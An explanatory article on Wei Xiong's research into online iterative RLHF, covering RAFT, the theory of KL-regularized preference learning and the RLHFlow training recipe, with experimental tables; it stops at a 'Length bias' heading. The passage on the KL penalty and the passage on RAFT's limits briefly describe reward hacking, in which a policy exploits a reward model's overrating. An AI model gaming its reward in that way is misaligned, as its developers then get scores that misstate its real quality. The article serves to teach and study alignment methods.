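# Wei Xiong's work on online iterative RLHF: theory and open recipes

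## From reinforcement learning theory to RAFT, 2021 to 2023

Wei Xiong is a machine-learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. He and his coauthors argue that a model should keep producing new answers and receiving judgements on them during training, rather than train only on judgements collected once, which is cheaper. In a curriculum vitae from early 2024, Xiong lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Science and Technology of China (2021) and an internship at Microsoft Research Asia in the same year. He then took a master's degree in mathematics at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023) under Tong Zhang, and in August 2023 began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Zhang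 and Nan Jiang. His homepage also lists a post as a student researcher at Google DeepMind from May 2024. An undated page of Zhang's research group, *Current Students*, lists him as a former member and a research scientist at OpenAI.

### RLHF in outline

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. It therefore gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then train it on example prompts with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training starts from the resulting model, called the initial model.

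SFT alone does not teach a model which of two plausible answers people like better. In a guide to the field, Guo and Xiong (2024) report a small test in which they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, only on responses that people had preferred. The probability of the rejected responses also rose and stayed above that of the preferred ones throughout. The model seemed to be learning what a response looks like in general.

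In preference training, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, producing a preference pair. Annotators cannot keep up with the volume of text that a model produces in training, so developers use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 5 and 4. This assumption is convenient but rather strong. It rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Guo and Xiong doubt that it holds when preferences from annotators with different tastes are pooled.

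Next, training adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. Without a constraint, the policy tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the initial model. The penalty also keeps responses varied, since a policy trained only to maximize reward would give the same top-scoring answer every time.

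Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable through small, controlled updates. A later alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

In offline training, developers fix the preference dataset before training starts. In each round of online iterative training, the current policy generates responses, people (or a substitute) judge them, and developers add the new judgements to the data. Guo and Xiong count training as online only if it collects new judgements. PPO with a fixed reward model generates new responses throughout training, but they still class it as offline because it collects no new judgements from the source of the preferences.

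The distinction matters because a reward model is reliable mainly on the kind of text it was trained on. Guo and Xiong point to an experiment in which one reward model stood in for the human annotators and another was trained on its labels. As the policy moved away from the initial model, the trained model's score kept rising while the "human" score peaked and then fell. They also compare two industrial systems. OpenAI's InstructGPT project took most of its comparisons from the initial model and worked best with a KL penalty weight of about 0.02, while Anthropic's Claude project, which seems to have collected new human judgements much more often, used 0.001. Collecting new judgements frequently may make the penalty less necessary, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two systems differ in many other ways.

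### The theory he brought with him

Xiong's first papers, which did not involve language, studied how an agent can learn a good policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. The agent has to balance exploiting the option that looks best on past data against exploring options it knows little about. A standard approach is optimism under uncertainty, in which the agent considers every hypothesis that still fits the data and acts on the most favourable one. It then either collects a high reward or learns that the hypothesis was wrong. *GEC* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proposed the generalized eluder coefficient, a measure of how hard this exploration is. It compares the agent's error in predicting how its newly updated policy will perform with its error on past data. When the coefficient is low, an agent that fits past data well can also predict its new policy's performance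 well. The paper proved that the total reward an optimistic sampling algorithm loses then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. It also showed that many decision problems that theorists had analysed separately have a low coefficient.

Offline, the agent cannot collect new data, so it makes sense to be pessimistic instead of optimistic and mark down any option on which the data are thin. How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how fully the dataset represents the choices a good policy would make. For a single agent, it is enough to cover the best policy. With Han Zhong and others, Xiong studied two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He writes on his homepage that in these games, data that cover the equilibrium are not sufficient. An equilibrium strategy is good because no opponent can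 profit by deviating, but records of equilibrium play contain no deviations, so they cannot be used to check this.

Two other lines of work had less influence on the work that followed. An older version of Xiong's homepage describes a 2021 algorithm for several players who learn at the same time which of many options give the highest rewards, and a 2023 method for learning when an adversary has corrupted some of the data.

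### RAFT

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the idea of coverage from offline reinforcement learning theory to explain why fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers usually gives worse results than PPO. To match the best policy, a dataset would have to contain the responses that policy might give. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so no dataset collected beforehand is likely to contain enough of them. But the model can generate as many responses as there is computing power to score.

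RAFT stands for reward-ranked fine-tuning. In each round, the current policy generates n responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores them, and RAFT keeps only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kept responses gives the next policy, and the rounds continue until the reward stops rising. The invented example below shows a single prompt, "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?", with n = 4.

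| Response | Reward | Kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| "Throw the shirt away." | −0.8 | no |
| "Scrub it hard in hot water." | 0.2 | no |
| "Use a stain remover." | 0.6 | no |
| "Blot it, cover it with salt, rinse it in cold water, then wash it." | 2.1 | yes |

The model trains on the last response as if a person had written it as an example answer. In the next round, both the average and the best of its four attempts should be better.

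Sampling n responses and returning the best one is an older method called best-of-n. It needs no training but requires n generations for every question a user asks. RAFT does this extra generation during training instead. A large n is a poor substitute for more rounds. Dong and colleagues show that the average reward of the best of n responses can exceed the policy's own average by at most an amount proportional to the square root of log n. Going from 8 responses to 32 raises that limit by only 29%. Repeated rounds avoid this limit because each one starts from an improved policy.

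RAFT needs less memory than PPO because it can run its steps separately. PPO usually keeps four models in memory together: the policy, a copy of the initial model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. RAFT can generate all the responses, unload the policy, load the reward model, score the responses, and then fine-tune, so any hardware that can run supervised fine-tuning on a model can run RAFT on it. RAFT also has fewer settings to adjust. The main ones are the batch size, n and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are; a KL penalty is optional. Because RAFT uses only the ranking of the responses, doubling every score changes nothing, whereas PPO is sensitive to the scale of the reward.

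RAFT with a fixed reward model is still offline by Guo and Xiong's definition, because it generates new responses in each round but collects no new preference judgements. Xiong later argued for an online iterative method that does both.

### The 2023 experiments

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of 112,000 training comparisons that Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained a smaller reward model, which picked the preferred response in about 75% of validation pairs. They ran both RAFT and PPO from the fine-tuned model. The table gives the average reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out preferred responses.

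| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| Initial model, after SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, n = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, n = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

RAFT with 32 responses per prompt reached the highest reward, above the 1.873 that the reward model gave to the dataset's preferred responses, and it lost less fluency than PPO. It took about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run. But PPO did as well or better for small changes to the model, and RAFT did better only once the reward had passed about 1.85.

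Both methods were optimizing the reward that the table reports, so independent judgements carry more weight. On 100 random prompts, human raters preferred RAFT 66 times and the PPO model with the stronger penalty 14 times, with 20 ties. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, they preferred RAFT 44 to 32, with 24 ties, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size. GPT-4 favoured RAFT more clearly in that second comparison, 69 to 28. But RAFT's responses were about a fifth longer than PPO's in the main comparison, and Guo and Xiong warn that language models used as judges tend to favour longer responses.

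The comparison between the two methods was also unequal. PPO ran out of memory on the team's eight GPUs, so they trained it with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model. They tried three penalty weights and two learning rates for PPO and left its sampling settings at the software's defaults. The results are good evidence that RAFT was the better choice for a laboratory with that hardware and software, but they do not settle how it compares with a well-tuned PPO at full scale. Xiong's later work used RAFT as a baseline for GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm.

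One side experiment complicates the argument for training a model on its own responses. Training GPT-Neo-2.7B on its own best responses raised its reward from −1.23 to 0.210, but training it on responses from LLaMA-7B, a larger and stronger model, raised it to 0.739. Fresh samples from the learner are useful because they show what it currently does, but samples from a stronger model can improve it more. RAFT also worked for image generation, where it adapted Stable Diffusion to a lower resolution in 8.4 minutes, compared with 415 minutes for a competing reinforcement learning method.

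### Contemporaries, and what "alignment" meant

RAFT was one of several similar methods that appeared within a few months. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF, from the same spring, as similar but independent work. RRHF also fine-tunes on high-reward responses but draws them from a wider range of sources. Meta's Llama 2 project used rejection sampling, the more common name for the same select-and-fine-tune loop, and followed it with PPO. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023), with Xiong as a co-first author, groups RAFT, Llama 2 and Google DeepMind's ReST as iterative versions of one technique. On his homepage, Xiong counts iterative best-of-n fine-tuning among the components of the frameworks behind LLaMA and Qwen. This is a fair remark about the technique, but it does not show that those teams took the technique from RAFT.

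RAFT aligns a model with whatever the reward model scores highly, which may differ from the human ethics and preferences that Dong and colleagues present as its target. If the reward model scores some bad responses highly, RAFT will select them and train on them, and a larger n makes it more likely to find them. Developers can read the selected responses and notice when something has gone wrong, which Dong and colleagues count as an advantage. This helps with the prompts in the training batches but doesn't limit what the model may do with other inputs. Average reward, fluency and win rates also give little information about its worst-case behavior.

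Guo and Xiong list six senses of alignment, taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that range from doing what the user instructs to doing what is morally right. They do not choose among them because their guide is about technique. The guide also raises a longer-term worry that people may one day be unable to supervise models more capable than themselves. Guo and Xiong name training by weaker models as one promising answer and ask for others, especially ones that do not rely on AI.

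### What RLHF costs

From January 2023 Xiong was also a founding member of LMFlow, an open toolkit for fine-tuning and running language models, and was responsible for its RLHF part. That year he began studying what researchers call the alignment tax, which is the loss of abilities that RLHF can cause in a model.

Lin and colleagues measured how RLHF affects a model's other abilities, using OpenLLaMA-3B and mainly RAFT-style training. As the reward rose, scores in French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense question answering improved for a time and then fell too. The team compared many remedies, including early stopping, penalizing changes to the weights, and LoRA. All of them preserved some ability but gave up some reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, almost the simplest option, gave the best trade-off. It beat mixing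 pre-training data back in on two of three benchmarks, although that remedy used up to four times as much pre-training data as RLHF data.

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers of the network hold features, such as the representation of words, that both kinds of task can use, so averaging those layers draws on a richer set of features. Averaging only the early layers raised reward and test scores together. This led them to a version with a separate mixing ratio for each block of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, it raised the reading comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93. The gain is modest, and without the same model's score before DPO, we can't tell how much of the loss it recovered. Lin and colleagues say that the tax has not gone away entirely.

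## The theory of iterative preference learning, from December 2023

In December 2023 Xiong and his coauthors extended a question from his earlier theoretical work to language models. They asked how many human comparisons RLHF needs and how much it matters which responses people compare. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) proved guarantees for offline training, online iterative training, and a hybrid that starts from an offline dataset and then adds to it. Their analysis includes the KL penalty that developers of language models were already using, whereas earlier theorists had mostly studied agents that maximize reward alone. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024.

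### The objective and its solution

Write r(x, a) for the reward of response a to prompt x, and π(a|x) for the probability that the policy gives that response. The policy should maximize

J(π) = average reward − η · KL(π‖π0)

The average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL term averages log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the policy matches the initial model π0, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the initial model rarely gives. The weight η sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π0.

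For any reward, the policy that maximizes J has an exact formula:

π⋆(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/η) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the initial model with its probabilities reweighted, and every response that was possible before remains possible.

Suppose the initial model gives only two answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. B's reward is 0.5 higher than A's, and η is 0.1. The formula multiplies B's odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which raises them from 1:99 to about 3:2, so the optimal policy gives B with probability about 0.60. The table sets A's reward to 0 and compares this policy with two others.

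| Policy | Probability of B | Average reward | KL penalty | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.039 |
| Optimal | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.209 | 0.091 |

Always giving the better answer earns the most reward, but the KL penalty cancels almost all of it. The best policy is random because raising the better answer's probability by the last few points would add more to the penalty than to the reward. Xiong and his coauthors want this randomness, and note that a model that only maximized a safety reward would tend to avoid answering at all.

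DPO follows from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, a) = η log(π⋆(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + η log Z(x). Since Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference between two responses to that prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. This is why DPO needs no separate reward model. For a pair in which people preferred w to l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( η log[π(w|x)/π0(w|x)] − η log[π(l|x)/π0(l|x)] )

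where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred response, relative to the initial model, by more than the rejected one.

### Why coverage matters

The DPO loss involves only the responses in the dataset. If a response never appears there, many policies can fit the data equally well but assign it different probabilities. Xiong and colleagues conclude that offline DPO and offline PPO are guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the dataset covers the whole space of prompts and responses, which is far too large to cover.

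In the two-answer example, 200 responses from the initial model would include B about twice, while 200 from the optimal policy would include it about 120 times. This matters because comparing A with A provides no information about which answer people prefer. If annotators compare 100 pairs drawn from the initial model, about two pairs would contain both A and B. If each pair instead has one response from the optimal policy and one from the initial model, about 60 would. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer B only 62% of the time, so two comparisons show little, but B would win a majority of 60 comparisons more than 95% of the time.

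The optimal policy is unknown at the start, but even a rough estimate helps. If the first round puts B's advantage at 0.2, the next policy gives B about 7% of the time instead of 1%, so the next batch of comparisons provides much more information about B. If the first estimate instead errs the other way, at −0.2, the policy would give B about once in 700 responses, and the error might never be discovered.

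The mismatch can be enormous for real responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an undated set of slides, Xiong compares the probabilities that two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, assign to the same responses. The average ratio is about exp(80), a 35-digit number, because small differences at each token multiply over a long response.

### The main agent and the enhancer

The online algorithm uses two policies, so that one can exploit the data while the other explores. Each round has four steps:

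1. Fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far.
2. Compute the best policy for that reward, using the formula above. This is the main agent.
3. Choose a second policy, the enhancer, whose responses differ from the main agent's in the ways about which the data say least.
4. Sample one response from each policy for every prompt in a batch, have people compare them, and add the results to the data.

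Only the main agent has to perform well, because it is the policy that developers will use. The enhancer's role is to make the comparisons informative, and its own responses may be worse. However, η times the KL divergence between the enhancer and the main agent must not exceed the uncertainty about the difference between them. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policies within this limit include the optimal one.

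The enhancer is chosen from a set that contains the optimal policy, and it is the policy in that set whose comparison with the main agent is most uncertain. The optimal policy's comparison with the main agent can therefore be no more uncertain than the enhancer's. Every batch of comparisons reduces this uncertainty. If the reward depends on d features, the estimate can be wrong in only d independent directions, so the uncertainty cannot stay large for much more than d rounds. Once it is small, the main agent must be close to optimal.

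When the offline dataset is already diverse, the search for uncertainty is unnecessary and the initial model can serve as the enhancer. Xiong and his coauthors call this the hybrid setting. The offline dataset must cover the difference between the optimal policy and the initial model, and it must be about as large as the new data. They consider the size requirement realistic because Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

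The KL penalty in every round is relative to π0. A concurrent method by Hoang Tran and others makes it relative to the previous round's policy instead. In the two-answer example, that penalty would limit the change in each round but hardly limit the total change. Three rounds with the correct reward would each multiply B's odds by 148, bringing B's probability above 0.9999.

### The guarantee, and how it compares with the offline one

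The online algorithm needs about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, and collects them in about d rounds of d/(γ²ε²) each. Here d is the number of features in the reward, and ε is the acceptable gap in J between the main agent and the optimal policy. γ equals 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)), where B bounds the size of the reward. Halving the acceptable gap or doubling the number of features therefore quadruples the number of comparisons.

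The proof assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features in which only the weights are unknown. In a neural network the features change during training, and no closed formula gives the uncertainty that the enhancer must maximize. The proof also assumes that one can compute the exact best policy for any reward, which DPO and PPO only approximate. The proof shows that at least one round produces a good policy, but developers still have to find that round with a validation set. If d were the width of a language model's last layer, it would run to thousands, and the theory would require thousands of rounds, while in practice developers run a handful.

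The dependence on γ is the most troublesome part of the bound. The value of 1/γ is about 5 when B = 1 and about 150 when B = 5, and the bound contains its square, so the number of comparisons rises nearly 900-fold. It rises because a comparison gives little information about the size of the gap when one response is much better than the other. People would prefer a response that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time and one that is 6 points better 99.8% of the time, and telling these rates apart takes many labels.

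The offline algorithm is pessimistic, as in Xiong's earlier work. It lowers the estimated reward of responses for which there is little data, then computes the best policy for the reduced reward. For fixed γ, the gap shrinks roughly as √(dC/n) for a dataset of n comparisons, where C measures how badly the dataset covers the difference between the optimal policy and the initial model. If C is around exp(80), no realistic amount of such data makes the gap small.

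Whatever the coverage, pessimism can keep the trained policy from scoring worse on J than the initial model. This holds with high probability in a version of the offline algorithm that measures uncertainty relative to the initial model. Xiong describes a common way to approximate pessimism in a neural network, which is to train five reward models separately and use the lowest of their scores.

The online guarantee contains no C because the algorithm creates its own coverage during training. This is the theoretical case for online iterative training, but it rests on comparing upper bounds, so it does not show that every offline method must do worse on a given problem.

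### The controlled experiment

To test the idea, Xiong and colleagues trained Open-LLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Another model, UltraRM-13B, replaced human annotators and also scored the results, so the paper calls its scores the gold reward. Every method used 77,000 comparisons labeled by UltraRM-13B. The offline methods received them all at the start. The hybrid method started with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 on new responses over two further rounds, each time restarting from the initial model and training on all the data collected so far.

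Two of the offline methods also generated new responses, but didn't use the gold judge to label them. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the first, RSO. It trains a reward model on the offline comparisons, uses it to select responses that resemble samples from the optimal policy, labels pairs of them with the same reward model, and runs DPO on the labeled pairs. The selection step accepts a response with probability exp(−(R − r)/η), where r is the response's reward and R is the highest possible reward. With η = 0.1, a response half a point below the top has a 0.7% chance of acceptance, so RSO can reject nearly every response it generates.

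Xiong and his coauthors proposed multi-step RSO to reduce this waste. It moves towards the target in stages, with η at 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1, and each stage samples from the policy the previous one produced. They calculate that with enough stages, the acceptance rate at every stage stays above 36%.

| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts | GPT-4 score against DPO | Mean response length |
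|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 | 240 |
| Hybrid online | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 | 263 |

The unfamiliar prompts come from UltraFeedback, a different dataset. The GPT-4 score is based on 100 prompts of the familiar kind and counts a win as 1 and a tie as a half. The preprint gives two conflicting GPT-4 scores for the hybrid method on the unfamiliar prompts, so the table omits that comparison.

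The hybrid method clearly beat offline DPO, with 42 wins, 13 losses and 45 ties as judged by GPT-4. The comparison was fair to DPO, since the team used the gold judge to pick the best DPO checkpoint. But multi-step RSO, which is still offline training in Guo and Xiong's sense, achieved about 85% of the same gain in gold reward without any new gold labels. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on responses close to the target policy's, and less from new judgements. Xiong and his coauthors still rank multi-step RSO below collecting new human feedback, because a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the initial model. This experiment may not have moved the policy far enough for that to matter much.

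The hybrid runs used the initial model as the enhancer, so they tested repeated data collection but not the search for uncertainty that the purely online guarantee depends on. The judge was a model that scored each response with a single number, which fits the Bradley-Terry assumption better than human judgments do. According to the paper, human annotators agree with each other only about 70% of the time.

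The hybrid method's responses grew from an average length of 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Reward models often score long answers higher, so length probably explains some of the improvement between rounds. It explains less of the final ranking, because multi-step RSO beat DPO although their responses were the same length, and RSO gained little despite producing the longest responses.

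A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-SFT, and the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The team explored by choosing among eight sampled responses per prompt, a shortcut that the later RLHFlow recipe also uses. The online method overtook offline DPO and RAFT in its second round. After the third, it won 30.49% of comparisons, or 24.17% after the benchmark's length correction. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 34.79%, but that model also had a stronger reward model, filtered prompts and additional prompts written with GPT-4's help, so the gain over 24.17% can't count as evidence for iteration.

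### When no single score explains the preferences

All of this assumes that a reward exists. Suppose that a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair when the actual split is two to one.

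In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) drop the reward and work directly with the probability that people prefer one response to another. They turn training into a game between two policies. Each policy is trained to produce the response that people prefer, with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which Xiong had previously studied in two-player games. The KL terms make this equilibrium unique, and the two policies are identical at equilibrium. If the initial model gives A, B and C equal probability, the equilibrium policy does too, and no competing policy can beat it more than half the time.

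If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the preference between two responses is a difference of rewards, and the game reduces to the earlier problem. The new framework is therefore strictly more general. Its online algorithm keeps the main agent and the enhancer, but the main agent plays the equilibrium of the preferences estimated so far. Xiong gives a guarantee of the same form as before, about d rounds of d/ε² comparisons, where d now measures the complexity of the preference model. Finding an equilibrium is computationally harder than maximizing a reward. The equilibrium also settles disagreements between people by majority, so a group with different tastes gets no policy of its own. Xiong's slides list rewards with several components, weighted differently for each user, as a separate line of work.

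The theory also simplifies by treating a whole response as one action with one reward. *DPO Meets PPO*, a 2024 paper by Han Zhong, Guhao Feng, Xiong and others, treats each token as an action. It takes a reward for every token from a model trained with DPO and uses those rewards in PPO, so that training can credit the parts of a response that made it better.

### What the KL term buys

The 2023 guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², the usual rate for problems with no KL penalty. Later work showed that this rate understates the penalty's benefit. Without a penalty, the best policy switches from response A to response B as soon as B's estimated reward passes A's, so a tiny estimation error can completely change which response it chooses. With the penalty, the policy shifts gradually, and a small shift near the optimum barely lowers the objective.

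In the two-answer example, an error of 0.1 in B's estimated advantage (0.4 instead of 0.5) lowers J by 0.0121. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts the loss to about a quarter, 0.0031, because the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error divided by η. Errors in an estimated reward typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the loss shrinks in proportion to the number itself. Reducing the loss tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many comparisons, while the older bound requires a hundred times as many.

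Heyang Zhao, Chenlu Ye and others proved a rate of this kind for sufficiently small ε in 2024, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They followed it in 2025 with *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, with Xiong as a coauthor. Regret is the total loss that an algorithm accumulates while it learns. If the loss in round t is proportional to 1/t, the total grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas the older analyses gave square-root growth. The benefit weakens as η becomes smaller, and it applies to J, the objective with the penalty included. A policy can be very close to the best J and still be well short of the highest available reward.

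Faster rates in ε do not remove the exponential dependence on the size of the reward. This dependence is worst for questions with one correct answer, where nearly everyone prefers the right response to a wrong one. In 2025, *Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, by Mingyu Chen and colleagues, gave an online algorithm whose data requirement grows only polynomially with the range of the reward.

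## The RLHFlow recipe for chat models, from 2024

Anthropic and Meta had reported large gains from iterative training of Claude and Llama 2, but they used PPO and did not release everything needed to repeat the work. Open projects mostly copied Zephyr, a 2023 model whose developers had published a full guide to offline DPO. These projects usually got their preference data from other models, often proprietary ones such as ChatGPT.

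Xiong started the RLHFlow project to fill this gap. In May 2024, Dong, Xiong and colleagues published *RLHF Workflow*, a complete recipe for online iterative training, with code, data and models. The team came from Salesforce AI Research and the University of Illinois. Xiong organized the project, wrote the first version of the iterative DPO code and ran most of the reward model experiments. Hanze Dong first showed that iterative DPO could match the best open models, and Bo Pang ran most of the final training.

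### A reward model in place of annotators

The team could not afford human annotators, so they trained a model to judge responses instead. They trained it on ten public datasets containing about 849,000 preference pairs in total. People had labeled only about a third of these pairs and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labeled the rest, so the "human feedback" in the recipe largely imitates the judgments of OpenAI's models.

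The reward model also stays fixed while the policy trains. Dong and colleagues call the method online because each round produces new responses and labels, but it is offline by Guo and Xiong's stricter definition, as is RAFT. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a fixed reward model still helps because reward models usually generalize better than policies.

They built two kinds of judge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model. The Bradley-Terry version scores one response at a time. The pairwise version compares two responses, labeled A and B, by the probability it assigns to the letter A relative to B. The team randomized the order of the responses in training because such models can favor whichever comes first. The table shows how often each judge picked the better response on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. UltraRM-13B is the older model used as the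 judge in Xiong's 2023 experiments.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted only | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise, 8B | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The pairwise model was clearly better at judging reasoning, perhaps because it can compare two solutions side by side. On other tasks, the two models were about equally accurate. The team still used the Bradley-Terry model to rank responses because ranking eight responses takes only eight scores, while comparing every pair would take 28 calls to the pairwise model. A length penalty is also easy to subtract from a score.

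A single score hides the trade-offs between qualities such as helpfulness and brevity. In directional preference alignment (DPA), Haoxiang Wang, Xiong and others score these qualities separately and let each user set the weights. If answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for brevity, and answer B scores 0.7 and 0.8, a user who puts 90% of the weight on helpfulness should get A (0.84 against 0.71), and one who weights the two equally should get B (0.75 against 0.60). In ArmoRM, a later reward model from the same group, a small network sets the weights based on the prompt, so that safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem. On his homepage, Xiong writes that the model approached the performance of Nemotron-4 340B, which is roughly 40 times larger.

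### One round of training

The team started from the base version of Llama-3-8B and did their own supervised fine-tuning on public data, so that others could reproduce every step. Each round then had four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each of 20,000 prompts from the current policy, at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7.
2. Score every response with the Bradley-Terry reward model.
3. Keep the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair, and drop the prompt if the two are identical.
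4. Run DPO for two epochs on all the pairs collected so far, with the initial model π0 as the reference and η = 0.1.

The recipe used three rounds, each with new prompts. Dong and colleagues give the number of responses per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another. Eight at each of two temperatures would make 16, which may explain the discrepancy. The example commands in the project's code guide, *Online RLHF*, use 4.

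Each round continued from the previous round's model, whereas the 2023 experiments had restarted from the initial model every time. This halved the training time with no visible loss of quality. The reference was still π0, so the KL penalty applied to the total change from the initial model.

Searching for uncertainty, as the enhancer does in theory, is impractical with a neural network, so in the third step Dong and colleagues aim for two policies that differ from each other but stay close to the current model. Choosing the best of n responses shifts a policy by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8.

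They write that their choice has the same theoretical guarantee, which seems too strong a claim. A large gap in scores means that the reward model gives one response a fairly high probability of being better, so even a human label would rarely add much. The reward model also labels the pairs it selects, so the labels cannot correct its mistakes. The shortcut efficiently moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, but it does not test uncertainty-guided exploration.

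Renjie Pi, Xiong and others proposed bootstrapped preference optimization (2024) for models that take images as input. The method uses deliberately flawed responses as the rejected ones, created by distorting the image or inserting plausible errors, so that the model learns to rely on what the image shows.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

Salesforce released the trained model, and its model card, *Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R*, gives the scores below. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate two-turn conversations out of 10, and Arena-Hard measures win rates on 500 difficult prompts from real users.

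| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| After offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| After iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 30.2 | 9.18 | 37.9 |

In 2024 it was impressive for an open recipe to beat Meta's own chat version of the same base model. Llama-3-8B is now an old, small model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

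The results are also weaker evidence for online training than they look. The offline baseline trained for one epoch on Nectar, a separate public preference dataset. The iterative model trained for longer, on different prompts, with labels from the team's own reward model. Its 8.8-point advantage on AlpacaEval 2 could come from any of these differences, as well as from sampling new responses during training.

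An ablation suggests that the choice of judge mattered a great deal. When the team ran the iterative recipe with UltraRM-13B, a weaker reward model, as the judge, the model scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below the offline DPO baseline, and 24.3 on Arena-Hard, slightly above it. Iteration with this judge therefore brought almost no benefit over the baseline, which was trained on different data.

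The gains were also concentrated in chat. On six academic tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and truthfulness, the iterative and offline models differed by at most 1.4 points. A second version of the recipe, described in a copy of the project's code guide on Ecosyste.ms' *Online RLHF*, shows a similar pattern. Changes to the supervised fine-tuning raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 30 to 41.1, and three rounds of preference training then raised it to 44.4.

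### Length bias

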